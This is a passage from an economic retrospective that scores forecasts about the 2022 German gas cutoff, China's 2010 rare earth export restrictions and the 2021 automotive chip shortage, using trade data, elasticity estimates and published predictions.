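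Subsidies lowered gas bills but kept the incentive to save. For example, suppose a household used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and its price rose from 5 cents to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. The government's "gas price brake" paid the difference between 25 cents and 12 cents on 80 percent of past use, which took €1,040 off a bill of €2,500. Each kilowatt-hour saved still cut the bill by 25 cents, compared with 12 cents under a price cap at that level. The scheme took effect only around the end of 2022, so it cannot explain the cuts that industry had already made. The retrospective does not estimate how much output the scheme saved.

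### What industry lost

Output in the energy-intensive industries, which include chemicals, paper, metals and glass, fell by close to 20 percent and had not recovered by the autumn of 2023. These industries make up 16.4 percent of industrial production, so the direct loss was about 3 percent of industrial production, or somewhat under 1 percent of GDP. Output in the rest of industry declined only slightly. If substitution had been impossible, industrial production would have fallen by about 26 percent, the same percentage as industry's gas use. Net imports of plastics, aluminium and rubber tyres rose.

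The national downturn was mild too. GDP grew by nearly 2 percent in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stood still for most of 2023. Spending on gas rose from about 1 percent of national expenditure to a peak of about 4 percent. Putting that rise and a 20 percent cut in gas into the one-factory formula gives an elasticity of about 0.14. This is only a rough check, because many households were on old contracts and not yet paying the new price.

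Critics can fairly say that Germany adapted partly by giving up production. The reply in the retrospective's appendix is that substitution always has a cost, and the dispute was over how large it would be. Georg Zachmann added that the worst-hit industries employ few people and contribute little to GDP. His point addresses forecasts about the whole economy, but not the harm to workers in industries such as chemicals. Another economist, Angelos Theodorakopoulos, asked whether Germany's new imports came from countries that themselves relied on Russian gas, in which case some of the dependence had only moved abroad.

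Hamilton instead questioned the one-factory formula because it holds labour and capital fixed, which rules out a recession by assumption. He added that inflation in 2022 left governments little room for the stimulus that the March study had relied on to prevent a recession. He agreed that the study's forecast had turned out largely correct.

### Could Germany have managed in April?

The economists had forecast the effects of an immediate stop, but Russia reduced the flow over the summer while Germany filled its storage. A stop in April might have been much worse. Moll and colleagues tested this by subtracting the Russian gas that Germany used or stored from April to August, about 100 TWh, from the 160 TWh left in storage at the end of the winter. Germany would still have had 60 TWh, a quarter of its storage capacity. In ECONtribute's *How Germany Made It Through Winter Without Russian Gas*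 (2023), Schularick said the results should finally end the debate.

By the same economists' figures, a year as cold as 2021 would have added about 61 TWh to demand, which would have emptied Germany's gas storage. Lower stocks would also have pushed prices up sooner, and users would probably have saved more, so a cold winter would not necessarily have caused a stoppage. But after an early cutoff, Germany would have needed either mild weather or a further cut in use.

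### Scoring the gas forecasts

| Forecast | What it claimed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Brudermüller, March 2022 | Four to five years to replace Russian gas | Failed, though Germany managed partly by using less |
| Kullmann, spring | A standstill without the chemical industry | Untested, because chemical output fell but did not stop |
| Hüther, April | 2.5 to 3 million more unemployed | Failed |
| Krebs and Prognos | GDP losses of up to 12 or 12.7 percent | Failed |
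| Bundesbank, April | A GDP loss of 5.1 percent | Probably too high |
| Bachmann and colleagues, March | A GDP loss of 0.5 to 3 percent | Held, as far as anyone can tell |

The last verdict is cautious because nobody can observe what GDP would have been with Russian gas. If Germany would otherwise have grown by 1 or 2 percent in the year from the autumn of 2022, GDP ended up 1.4 to 2.4 percent lower than it would have been, partly because of inflation and higher interest rates. The loss could have reached 12 percent only if the economy had been heading for a boom.

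The 2022 German gas disruption was level 2 for the economy as a whole, because it hurt the heaviest gas users while most industry kept producing. For the energy-intensive industries alone, it was level 3. The predicted trigger, a stop in Russian gas deliveries, did occur, though in stages and on Russia's initiative. The prediction of a net loss was wrong because imports replaced most of the missing gas. The prediction that the whole economy would stop was also wrong, so claims about how long such a stop would last remain untested.

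## New supply and redesign: rare earths after 2010

Germany closed most of its gas gap by buying from countries that already had gas to sell. Buyers of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, catalysts and lamps, had almost no alternative suppliers in 2010, because Chinese companies produced about 97 percent of the world's supply. That summer China cut its exports. To rely less on China, buyers had to open mines and processing plants or redesign their products, which can take years. Forecasters therefore had better reasons to predict a lasting shortage than they had for neon or gas.

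### From ore to magnet

Rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals: scandium, yttrium and the 15 elements from lanthanum to lutetium. Most are fairly common. GAO's *Rare Earth Materials in the Defense Supply Chain* (2010), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, lists reserves of 99 million tonnes, enough for about 800 years at the 2009 rate of production. China had just over a third of these reserves.

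Turning ore into a magnet takes five steps, and Chinese companies dominated each one.

| Step | China's share of world output, about 2009 | US production |
|---|---|---|
| Mining the ore | 97 percent | None |
| Separating it into oxides of single elements | 97 percent | Limited |
| Refining the oxides into metal | Practically all | None |
| Making alloys | 89 percent | Limited |
| Making neodymium magnets | 75 percent | None |

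Rare earths are difficult to separate because they occur in the same ores and react almost identically. Many ores also contain radioactive thorium. A mine can produce only the elements in its deposit. Mountain Pass in California, the world's main source until the mid-1980s, has plenty of cerium and lanthanum but little dysprosium, a scarcer element that helps magnets withstand heat. Its separation plant closed in 1998 after regulatory trouble over a waste-water pipeline, and the mine closed in 2002. A new mine outside China therefore reduces dependence on China only if someone also builds plants to process its ore, and the ore may not contain the element in short supply.

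### The quota and the trawler

China had set export quotas on rare earths since 1999. In July 2010 it cut the quota for the second half of the year by 72 percent, lowering the annual total from 50,145 tonnes in 2009 to 30,258 in 2010, according to *Case study Rare earth elements*. The government said it wanted to fight illegal mining and pollution. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel later rejected that defence and found that the quotas served industrial policy, because they gave manufacturers in China cheaper access to rare earths than their foreign rivals had.

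On 7 September a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coastguard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan detained the captain and on 19 September extended his detention. Two days later Japanese companies began reporting that rare earth shipments from China had stopped. According to Wang, Cook and Teixeira's *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, Japan released the captain on 25 September. Chinese customs offices cleared some shipments within days, but traders complained of delays until mid-November.

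### Whether China imposed an embargo

China never announced an embargo, and Premier Wen Jiabao denied in early October that it had obstructed the trade. But China Economic Review's *China resumes rare earth exports* quoted Japan's economy minister, Banri Kaieda, as saying, "In reality there is an export ban on rare earths."

The best Japanese evidence is a survey that the industry ministry sent to 152 companies. According to *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi 2018), 66 companies replied, and all 31 that traded in rare earths reported obstacles. Some 45 percent said their goods were stuck in the customs area, 35 percent said Chinese customs had refused their export licences, and 25 percent said officials had demanded new paperwork they could not supply. Companies in trouble are more likely to answer such a survey, and Vekasi notes that Japanese businesses had an incentive to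 exaggerate.

The political scientist Iain Johnston disputes that China embargoed rare earth exports to Japan. His *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?* (2013) challenged the wider belief that Chinese diplomacy had become more aggressive. He argued that an embargo should have reduced arrivals of every kind of rare earth at every port, but Japanese customs data showed no obvious pattern. East Asia Forum's *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?* (2013) also questioned the ban.

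The most direct reply is *Market structure and economic sanctions*, by the political scientists Gholz and Hughes (2021). They argue that the normal trade is so small that one modest ship carrying some smuggled rare earths could meet a large part of Japan's demand and hide the embargo in the statistics. An official and a newspaper reporter also told them that Beijing had issued an order, which customs houses carried out unevenly. Wang and his co-authors add that monthly totals mix cheap cerium with far more valuable elements, and that rising prices can conceal falling tonnage. They also cite traders who said that exporters with unused quota had "been dissuaded" from shipping, which the July cut cannot explain.

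Some kind of order therefore seems likely. But if a few smuggled cargoes could hide the embargo in the customs data, they could also have made it nearly harmless, which makes 2010 a weaker example of China's power over foreign factories.

### Forecasts and prices

Five months before the collision, GAO had reported industry estimates that rebuilding a complete American supply chain might take up to 15 years. Opening a mine would take 7 to 15 years once the company had the money, and developing a pilot plant to turn oxides into metal would take another 2 to 5. Foreign companies held patents on neodymium magnets, some running until 2014.

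Predictions became more urgent after September. Kaieda called the shortage a large impediment to economic growth. The American Security Project's *Rare Earth Metals and US Security* reported that some analysts thought it was already too late to avoid a global shortage. Conversable Economist's *The Rare Earths Shortage* (2015) mentions an April 2011 *Technology Review* article titled "The Rare-Earth Crisis". These warnings did not specify which factories would stop or for how long.

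Prices seemed to confirm the warnings. Cerium rose from $4.15 a kilogram in January 2010 to $150.55 at its peak, according to the website Human Progress. The prices of other elements rose at least tenfold. Prices peaked in the second half of 2011 and then fell most of the way back.

Cerium's price rose so steeply partly because China set its export quota in tonnes. An exporter earns most from each permitted tonne by shipping a valuable element, so buyers of a cheap one must pay extra to get a place in the quota. An extra $100 per kilogram multiplies a $4 price by 26 but raises a $400 price by only a quarter. Fear must also have raised prices, because terbium rose tenfold despite starting out far more expensive than cerium.

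### How much was missing

China cut its 2010 export quota by about 20,000 tonnes, or 16 percent of world output in 2009, and never withheld anything close to 97 percent of the world's supply. The 20,000 tonnes overstates the loss, because exporters had left much of the earlier quotas unused. Collins and Erickson (2010) calculated in *Gray Gold* that exporters had used 66 percent of the quota in 2008 (about 31,000 tonnes) and 53 percent in 2009 (about 27,000 tonnes). The 2010 quota of 30,258 tonnes was roughly what they had legally shipped in 2008 and more than they had shipped in 2009, a recession year.

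Demand was recovering in 2010, however, and Vekasi finds that importers came closer to the limit that year than in any other she studied. China also tightened controls on its own mining, and world output fell by about 30,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, though Chinese users bore part of that loss. The net loss outside China was therefore between almost nothing and a quarter of supply. A loss of a quarter would have been serious for an input with few substitutes.

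### How users coped

Stocks helped less than they did with neon in 2022. Gholz and Hughes could not establish from public documents that the Japanese government had any stockpile of rare earths in 2010, and companies that held stocks were reluctant to use them. Santoku, a large Japanese rare earth company, had stored a year's supply of grinding waste from magnet factories, which it could recycle into new magnets once prices were high enough. Its customers demanded that Santoku double this reserve instead of drawing on it. Korean chipmakers also hoarded neon.

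Disguised exports made up for some of the missing supply, as Eugene Gholz described in a 2014 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Rare Earth Elements and National Security*. The quotas at first left out ferroalloys, so an exporter could mix rare earths with some iron and ship the alloy without using any quota. China closed that gap in May 2011.

Smugglers exported rare earths outside the quota. Nobody measured how much, but Japanese customs data suggest that the amount was large. *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (Seaman 2012) reports that Japan imported 28,500 tonnes in 2010, 82 percent of it (about 23,400 tonnes) directly from China. If China had exported only its quota, fewer than 7,000 tonnes would have been left for the rest of the world, although Japan usually took just 50 to 60 percent of Chinese exports. Either Japan took an unusually large share that year or much more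 left China than the quota allowed. Differences in how the two countries weigh and classify the material may explain some of the gap.

Trading houses also sent cargoes through third countries, which made it harder for China to single out Japan. Japan's imports from Vietnam rose from 334 tonnes in 2009 to 1,282 in 2011, before Vietnam produced significant quantities of its own. Laos, which had no working rare earth mine, first appeared in the statistics in 2011.

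Magnet makers learned to use less rare earth material. Some recycled their own production waste and recovered up to 30 percent of the raw material they needed. In January 2011 General Motors filed a patent for a powder coating that cut the dysprosium and terbium in a magnet by at least 20 percent without weakening it. Hitachi Metals had reduced the dysprosium in its motor magnets by 2013, and Toyota cut the amount in its Prius by 2016. Replacing rare earth magnets entirely was harder, since ferrite magnets can do the same job in an electric car but weigh about 30 percent more. Researchers also developed catalysts that contain less cerium, but published some of that work only in 2017, long after prices had fallen.

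Glass makers found it easier to switch than magnet makers did. They had been polishing high-end glass with cerium oxide, and several moved to other powders, including some made with zirconium. The polish never becomes part of the glass, so they could change it without redesigning the product. Magnet makers could not do the same, because the rare earth gives a magnet its properties.

The Japanese government paid for much of the redesign. It offered about 42 billion yen ($513 million) in subsidies, and 160 projects qualified. Of these, 65 were to use less rare earth material or find substitutes, 62 were for recycling and only seven were for new sources of supply. The other 26 covered experiments and the assessment of facilities.

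Japan imported 6,100 tonnes of rare earths in the first half of 2012. At that rate, its imports for the full year would have been 57 percent lower than in 2010 (Seaman writes 67 percent, but his tonnages give 57). Seaman attributes most of the fall to a stagnant economy and the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, and the rest to more economical use, recycling and substitutes. Stockpiling probably exaggerated the fall, since companies that had overbought in 2010 could use their stocks later. Some Japanese manufacturers had also begun to move production to China, where the quotas did not apply. This kept their factories running but did not reduce their dependence on China.

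By 2012, China's export quota hardly mattered. According to *'No Embargo' of Rare Earths on Japanese Firms* (2012), China exported only 9,967 tonnes of rare earths worldwide in the first nine months of that year, about a third of the 2011 quota.

### Why new mines came late and lost money

New supply arrived after prices had peaked in 2011. The Australian company Lynas began producing light rare earths at its separation plant in Malaysia in 2013. The Malaysian government had approved the project in 2007, so Lynas, like the Korean neon plant, could deliver by then only because it had started before the crisis. In the United States, Molycorp had bought the Mountain Pass mine in 2009 and was already trying to reopen it. Its output also took at least two years to reach the market, and both companies produced less than planned.

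Rare earth prices had fallen by the time the new mines were ready to sell. A hypothetical mine that costs $500 million to build, produces 10,000 tonnes a year and spends $10 on each kilogram would earn back its construction cost in one year at a price of $60 a kilogram. At $12, it would earn $20 million a year and need 25 years. This is dangerous for owners who borrow when the price is high, because they may have to repay the loan after it has fallen.

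Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015 and Mountain Pass shut again. A new company, MP Materials, reopened the mine in 2018, with a Chinese rare earth miner as a minority shareholder. Lynas survived because Japanese investors supported it through the years of low prices, and by early 2018 it was profitable. GAO's sources had foreseen the danger in April 2010, when they said investors feared that Chinese producers would undercut American prices.

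Magnet makers and glass polishers helped to end the shortage by using less rare earth material, but this also lowered prices, and Molycorp needed high prices to repay its debts. High prices encourage users to save material and companies to open mines, but saving is quicker and can lower prices enough to ruin the new mines.

### Innovation outside China

Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, studied how the shock affected the industries that use rare earths. It hit all of them at once, but some use far more rare earths than others, or use elements that are harder to replace. The economists measured this exposure for each industry by adding up, over five elements,

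amount needed × difficulty of replacing it.

The amount of rare earths an industry uses includes what its suppliers use, and experts had scored, from 0 to 100, how hard the metals are to replace. Alfaro and her colleagues then compared 2002–2009 with 2010–2018. If the exposed industries pulled ahead of others in the same country only after 2010, the shock is a likely cause.

To measure innovation, they collected about 30,000 patents related to rare earths and used the language model GPT-4 to match them to industries and identify those for using rare earths more efficiently or replacing them. Outside China, an industry whose exposure was one standard deviation above average had a 7.4 percent larger stock of such patents after 2010 than it would otherwise have had. In China the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

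Exports from such an industry outside China grew 0.35 percentage points faster each year, which would add up to roughly 3 percent by 2018. Productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grew about 0.19 points faster in the full sample of countries and about 0.5 points faster in Japan, while exposed industries in China fell behind. The full-sample productivity estimate is less certain than the export estimate because it is significant only at the 10 percent level.

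Their explanation depends on the elasticity of substitution between rare earths and labour, which they estimate is well below one in most industries. When an input is that hard to replace, its share of total costs rises with its price, as gas did in Germany, and inventions that save some of it become more valuable. In their model, such inventions offset almost all of other countries' income losses. With technology held fixed, those countries lose considerable income and China gains substantially.

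A boom in electric cars and wind turbines is an unlikely explanation for the pattern, because the patent surge faded after China lifted its quotas in 2015 while demand for green technology did not. The economists also control for demand, subsidies and overall patenting. A more serious problem is that they compare industries with one another. An exposed industry can outgrow the rest of its country's manufacturing and still be worse off than it would have been with cheap rare earths. Patents also take years to become products, so this mechanism explains little about how factories coped in 2011.

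### The dependence that remained

By weight, China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from over 90 percent before the dispute to around 60 percent in early 2018. Vekasi measured the spread of suppliers with an index that is 0 when a country buys everything from one place and approaches 1 when it buys a little from many. Apart from a small correction for the number of suppliers, the index is one minus the sum of the squared shares. Buying 90 percent from one country and 10 from another gives 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18, while a split of 60, 20 and 20 gives 0.56. Japan's index rose from about 0.2 before 2010 to about 0.6. The United States, which faced the same prices and quotas but no embargo, reached only about 0.4 by 2014. Vekasi concludes that the political threat drove Japan's search for suppliers more than the quotas or prices did.

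That search changed less than the figures suggest. CSIS's *China’s Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan* reports that in 2024 Japan still bought 63 percent of its rare earth metals from China and 32 percent from Vietnam, whose own industry is closely tied to China's. These figures cover only metals, while Vekasi's include compounds, so comparing them does not show whether China's share has risen since 2018. Worldwide, China's share of mining had fallen to about 60 percent by 2023, but it still did about 90 percent of the processing, so much of the new ore from elsewhere had to pass through Chinese plants.

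The dependence mattered again when China introduced new export controls in 2025 and added more, aimed at Japan, in January 2026. Japan imported 13 tonnes of dysprosium material in the first half of 2026, 82 percent less than two years earlier, according to Japanese trade statistics reported by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%, underscoring reliance on China* (2026).

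Gholz and Hughes treat the 2010 embargo as strong evidence against the effectiveness of economic sanctions, because China had nearly every advantage and Japan still avoided most of the harm. They concede that the embargo may have failed because China never fully committed to it. It ended soon after the captain went home, and the quotas that followed left room for smugglers. The episode therefore shows how well users can adapt to a loosely enforced restriction, but it is much weaker evidence about a strict one that lasts for years.

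### Scoring the rare earth forecasts

| Forecast | What it claimed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GAO's industry sources, April 2010 | Up to 15 years to rebuild a US supply chain | Held as a warning of long dependence, though even 15 years proved too short |
| Owner of Mountain Pass, April 2010 | Full-scale mining and separation by 2012 | Failed |
| Kaieda, September 2010 | A large impediment to Japan's economic growth | Too vague to score |
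| Analysts cited by the American Security Project | Too late to avoid a global shortage | Failed for factory output, though prices soared |

The shortage forecast and the dependence forecast turned out differently because they concerned different lengths of time. Replacing the whole Chinese supply chain has taken more than 15 years. Users only had to cover the shortfall caused by the quotas, which they did within about two years by buying smuggled rare earths, using less and switching to substitutes.

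Rare earths in 2010 were level 1. Prices rose more than tenfold, but the industries that depended most on rare earths kept producing. The closest case to lost output was in China, where manufacturers that used Japanese components complained of disruption before shipments resumed. The trigger claim was correct for the quota cut and probably for the embargo. The net loss claim was wrong where forecasters treated China's 97 percent share as the amount at risk. The stoppage claim was wrong where forecasters made it clearly enough to score, and predictions of how long a stoppage would last remain untested.

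## Parts that could not be replaced in time: the chip shortage of 2021

Magnet makers coped with scarce dysprosium by using less of it in each magnet. Carmakers could not do the same with computer chips, because a car cannot be sold without the chip that controls its brakes. The chip shortage cut car production in 2021 by more than 9.5 million vehicles, according to S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is – mostly – over for the auto industry* (2023). That was about 11 percent of the 84.6 million vehicles that the consultancy AlixPartners had expected the industry to build that year (Bloomberg 2021). Most forecasters in the earlier cases overestimated the damage, but those who followed this shortage had to keep raising their estimates.

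### Cancelled orders and full factories

Carmakers seldom dealt with the factories that made their chips. They bought parts from suppliers such as Bosch and Continental, which bought chips from designers such as NXP and Infineon. The designers made some chips themselves and sent much of the work to foundries, which make chips for other companies. Bloomberg's *A Year of Poor Planning Led to Carmakers' Massive Chip Shortage* (2021) reports that companies throughout the chain preferred to keep stocks low. When the pandemic cut car sales in the spring of 2020, the suppliers therefore cancelled orders that they had planned to place with foundries for the first half of the year.

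The foundries sold the capacity that carmakers had given up to other customers. People stuck at home were buying gadgets, and phone makers were preparing 5G handsets such as the iPhone 12, which needed up to 40 percent more silicon than 4G models. IHS Markit found that the new phones, along with Sony's and Microsoft's new game consoles, had taken up that capacity. When carmakers wanted more chips in late 2020, they had to wait behind these other customers.

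Chip factories had little spare capacity. The US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reports that they had run at over 90 percent of capacity since the second quarter of 2020, which is very high for plants whose machines need regular maintenance. The scarcest chips were mostly old designs, including microcontrollers, the small processors that control a single function such as a window or a brake. Plants make these with processes of 40 to 250 nanometres. Chip companies put most of their new investment into far more advanced processes, so few new factories could have made these parts.

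Carmakers also had no quick way to get more chips. A chip takes about three months to make, and TSMC put the interval from chip production to car production at six months or more, according to Bill Jewell of the consultancy Semiconductor Intelligence. A carmaker whose sales recovered in October 2020 could not have fitted new chips before April 2021, even if a foundry had accepted its order immediately. Building a new factory takes about two years. Switching to another company's chip is also slow, because carmakers have to test the replacement for safety and reliability, which can take longer than making it. Chips made for phones often fail to meet the car industry's standards.

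Stocks could have bridged part of this delay. Among buyers surveyed by the Commerce Department, the median stock of the chips they found hardest to get fell from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than five in 2021, while median demand for them rose by up to 17 percent. If supply had stayed flat, buyers would have been short by about 15 percent (17 ÷ 117). Five days of stock would cover that gap for only about a month, but 40 days would have covered it for nearly nine months (40 ÷ 0.15 = 267 days).

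### Nobody had sounded the alarm

A missed onset is a disruption that begins without a forecast, the opposite of a false alarm. The car industry's orders are the best evidence that it did not expect the chip shortage. In the third quarter of 2020, one foundry told all its customers that it might be time to order more, and the car-chip companies were the last to do so. TSMC's automotive customers were still reducing their orders that quarter. A Continental spokesperson later told DW that volumes had grown much faster than market experts expected.

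By January 2021 Ford, Toyota, Nissan, Volkswagen and Fiat Chrysler had all cut production. An analyst may have published a warning before then, and the foundry did give one privately, but the companies with the most to lose acted as if there had been no warning.

Carmakers ran short of chips largely because other industries had bought the capacity they gave up. Factory fires also reduced the supply of chips during the pandemic, according to the Commerce Department. Forecasters who study chokepoints look for a mine, a strait or a factory that might fail, not for a shift in orders between industries. The information that could have revealed the problem was also scattered along the supply chain. The Commerce Department found that chip producers don't always have a clear view of demand, and that buyers don't always know where their chips are made.

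Counting only published warnings can show how often they were false, but it leaves out shortages that arrived without one. Those shortages matter when estimating how often supply crises happen.

### A freeze and a fire

In February 2021 a winter storm cut off electricity, gas and water in much of Texas. NXP shut both of its chip factories in Austin on 15 February (NXP, 2021). It resumed initial operations in March, after losing about a month of production. Samsung's plant in the city took over a month to return to full capacity, and the shutdown affected 71,000 wafers, according to Data Center Dynamics.

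The next accident was at Naka in Japan, where Renesas makes microcontrollers and other chips for cars. Early on 19 March a plating machine caught fire. Renesas' *UPDATE 3* (2021) reports damage to 11 machines, about 2 percent of the equipment in the building. Production still stopped in the whole building because its two floors work as a single production line.

Renesas said that it or outside foundries could make about two-thirds of the building's products elsewhere. But demand was so high that the substitute factories were already full and could not make all of these products at once. In a year with lower demand, a 2 percent loss of equipment might have caused little disruption.

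Renesas's own forecast was fairly good. In *UPDATE 4* (2021), published on 30 March, the company raised the count to 23 machines and predicted that shipments would fully recover about 100 days after the fire if all the replacement equipment arrived by the end of April. *UPDATE 10* (2021) reports that production recovered fully on 24 June, the 97th day, but that Renesas did not expect shipments to recover until around the third week of July.

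Covid lockdowns in Malaysia worsened the shortage that summer. Production losses peaked in the third quarter at an estimated 3.5 million vehicles, about a sixth of normal quarterly output. The Malaysian shutdowns were short compared with the closure of the Ukrainian neon plants, but the Commerce Department noted that a chip plant closed for two or three weeks could stop an American factory that held three to five days of stock.

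### Cost estimates that kept rising

In January 2021 Sig Huber, a consultant and former head of purchasing at Fiat Chrysler, told Bloomberg that the shortage would close "a plant here or a plant there". He expected losses far smaller than those of 2020, when world car production fell by 16 percent, or about 14 million vehicles. The loss in 2021 was about two-thirds as large as the 2020 loss. Matt Blunt, who led the American carmakers' trade council, expected the effects to last through the first half of the year and perhaps into the third quarter.

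AlixPartners' early estimates of what the shortage would cost carmakers were too low. *The semiconductor shortage to cost global automakers $110 billion in revenues* (2021), released on 14 May, nearly doubled the firm's figure from late January. Ford had just told investors that it would build only half the vehicles it had planned for the second quarter, according to Fortune (2021). On 23 September, *Shortages related to semiconductors to cost the auto industry $210 billion* (2021) nearly doubled the estimate again.

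| Date of estimate | Source | Vehicles lost in 2021 | Lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | AlixPartners | 2.2 million | $61 billion |
| May 2021 | AlixPartners | 3.9 million | $110 billion |
| September 2021 | AlixPartners | 7.7 million | $210 billion |
| October 2021 | S&P Global | 8.3 million | Not given |
| July 2023, looking back | S&P Global Mobility | Over 9.5 million | Not given |

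Each AlixPartners estimate works out to $27,000 to $28,000 per vehicle, so the estimates differ only in the number of vehicles lost. At that rate, 9.5 million lost vehicles would be worth about $260 billion, more than four times the January estimate.

Part of the error was bad luck, since the freeze, the fire and the Malaysian lockdowns all came after January. A forecaster could not have predicted the fire at Naka, but some accident is likely in any year, and by January it was clear that factories had no slack to absorb one. The three revisions also all raised the forecast. If a forecast is unbiased, later corrections should be about as likely to lower it as to raise it, so three rises in a row would happen by chance one time in eight. That suggests bias but is weak evidence on its own.

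The final count is uncertain too. S&P Global Mobility compared carmakers' announcements with its own estimate of what they had planned to build, so overambitious plans would inflate the loss. Carmakers were also short of steel, resin and workers. Emkay's *Microchip Shortage* (2023) reports that AutoForecast Solutions, which also counts lost vehicles, put the loss at more than 10.5 million for 2021 and nearly 4.4 million for 2022. S&P Global Mobility's figure for 2022 is 3 million.

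Forecasts for 2022, by contrast, were too high by either count. In October 2021, S&P Global expected another 5.7 million vehicles to be lost, 30 to 90 percent more than the two companies' later counts.

### Why a $500 input stopped a $27,000 product

The chips in an average car were worth about $500 in 2020, less than 2 percent of the car's price. For cars, the one-factory formula from the German gas case gives an output loss of less than 1 percent, assuming that chips are 2 percent of costs, the chip shortage is 15 percent and the elasticity of substitution is 0.1. The industry lost about 11 percent. Nobody measured the chip shortage for cars alone, but if it was about 15 percent, the elasticity must have been close to 0.01.

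Part of the reason is that a car contains many chips and cannot be completed if even one is missing. AlixPartners put the number at up to 1,400 for a typical vehicle, and Bloomberg at more than 3,000 for some premium ones. Suppose a model needs 100 different types of chip and each is in stock on 99 days out of 100. If the shortages are independent, all 100 types are in stock on only 37 percent of days (0.99^100). A carmaker would have paid $50 for a missing $1 chip, but chipmakers could not have made one that week even at that price.

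Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, had measured how far factories can adjust when parts stop arriving. They studied the earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan on 11 March 2011 and cut its manufacturing output by about 15 percentage points. The disaster directly disrupted production only in Japan, so it offered a rare chance to see how missing parts alone affect factories elsewhere. Japanese-owned firms outside Japan were the most exposed, because they got nearly 22 percent of their inputs, by cost, from Japan, compared with 1 percent for other firms.

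The economists had monthly customs records of the parts each firm imported but no monthly figures for its output. They used the firm's exports to Canada and Mexico instead, assuming it sent a fixed share of its production there. To remove seasonal swings and changes in American demand, they compared the Japanese-owned firms with other multinationals, weighted to match them in size and industry.

For the average Japanese-owned firm, imports of parts fell to about $4 million a month below trend in June, and exports to about $2 million below in May. The two falls were almost the same as percentages of their usual levels. If the firms had been able to replace the missing parts, output would have fallen by a smaller percentage than imports, so Boehm and his colleagues concluded that the elasticity was close to zero.

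They then fitted a fuller model that separates two kinds of substitution. For Japanese-owned firms, they estimated an elasticity of 0.2 between Japanese parts and other materials, and one of 0.03 between all materials and the firm's own labour and machinery, so extra workers are almost no help when parts are missing. For other firms that bought from Japan, the elasticity between materials was higher, at 0.42 to 0.62.

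Japanese-owned firms imported mostly from within their own corporate groups, which may have made it harder to turn to an outside supplier. The disruption was also brief, since American imports from Japan had recovered by July 2011, and the economists caution that an elasticity depends on the time span and type of shock. Their study is good evidence about the first months of a parts shortage but weaker evidence about the second year. Carmakers lost production of over 9.5 million vehicles in 2021, 3 million in 2022 and about 524,000 in the first half of 2023. Either better substitution or a growing supply of chips could explain this decline.

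### Predictions of when it would end

Forecasters predicted a longer shortage as 2021 went on. The third quarter, which Blunt had given as the limit, turned out to be the worst point. In May Jochen Hanebeck, Infineon's operations chief, told Fortune that supply would be tight in 2022 and that new capacity would arrive only in 2023. At the Munich car show in September, Ola Källenius, the head of Daimler, expected shortages into 2023, though less severe by then, according to *Tiny chips cast big shadow over Munich car show*. That month Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chip designer AMD, predicted that the shortage would start to ease in late 2022.

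The longest forecasts came in the spring of 2022. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, had earlier pointed to 2023 but now expected the overall shortage to last into 2024, according to Gizmodo Australia. He reasoned that the shortage was prolonging itself because it had begun to delay the machines that chip factories need. The backlog at ASML, which makes such machines, gave this some support. *Intel CEO Thinks Chip Shortage Will Stretch to 2024*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that the company could fill only 60 percent of its orders that year. Intel also had a reason to stress how long the shortage would last, because it stood to gain from the $52 billion in chip subsidies that Congress was considering.

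Within about two months, much of the chip market was in surplus. The Hindu's *Computer chips face toilet paper hoarding moment as shortage turns to glut* (2022) dates the change to three weeks from late May to June, when inflation, the war in Ukraine and a Covid lockdown in China reduced spending on computers and phones. The memory chip maker Micron said it would cut production. In July, TSMC expected the supply chain to take a few quarters to work off its excess stock, according to Supply Chain Dive. Memory was scarce again by 2025.

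The glut gave carmakers little relief, because they needed different, older chips. Quartz reported that GM, Toyota and Honda were still blaming chip shortages for lower sales that summer. In April, Volkswagen's finance chief, Arno Antlitz, had said the structural undersupply would probably end only in 2024 (Reuters, 2022, *Chip undersupply to last until 2024, says Volkswagen CFO*). In September, Volkswagen's purchasing chief, Murat Aksel, expected a shortfall through 2023 and perhaps beyond (Brogan, 2022, *Chip crunch to continue through 2023*).

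Volkswagen's forecasts are harder to fault than Intel's. In July 2023 demand still exceeded supply for several types of chip, but the shortage had reduced world car production by only about 1 percent in the first half of the year, and S&P Global Mobility judged that chips were no longer limiting output. AutoForecast Solutions had predicted 2.8 million lost vehicles for 2023, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Chip Problem Continues to Lesser Degree* (2023). At the first-half rate counted by S&P, the industry would have lost about 1 million.

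In early 2021, when the shortage was new, forecasters expected it to pass quickly. In early 2022, after it had gone on for more than a year, some expected it to last two more years. Both groups were wrong, perhaps because they relied too much on how things looked at the time.

### How double ordering hides the end of a shortage

Double ordering, in which customers order more than they need or place the same order with several suppliers, makes the end of a shortage especially hard to see. Suppose a factory needs 100 chips a month, but its supplier can fill only 60 percent of each order. The factory orders 167 in the hope of getting 100. If every customer does the same, nobody gets more chips, and the supplier's order book is two-thirds larger than true demand.

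Now suppose the supplier raises its output to 100. Each factory gets everything it needs, but the supplier is still filling only 60 percent of its orders, so its records show a severe shortage in the month the shortage ends. Factories then cancel the extra orders. Those with two months of spare stock that they want to use up over half a year order only 67 chips a month. Their orders fall by 60 percent, although they use as many chips as before.

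How much double ordering took place in 2021 and 2022 is uncertain. Bloomberg reported in January 2021 that makers of consumer electronics were stockpiling unusually large numbers of chips for fear of further disruption. Early in the shortage, SVMI quoted an analyst named Bryson who doubted that double ordering explained it. He was probably right about the start, since factories were full and people were buying more devices. Double ordering better explains how quickly the shortage reversed, though spending on phones and computers fell at the same time.

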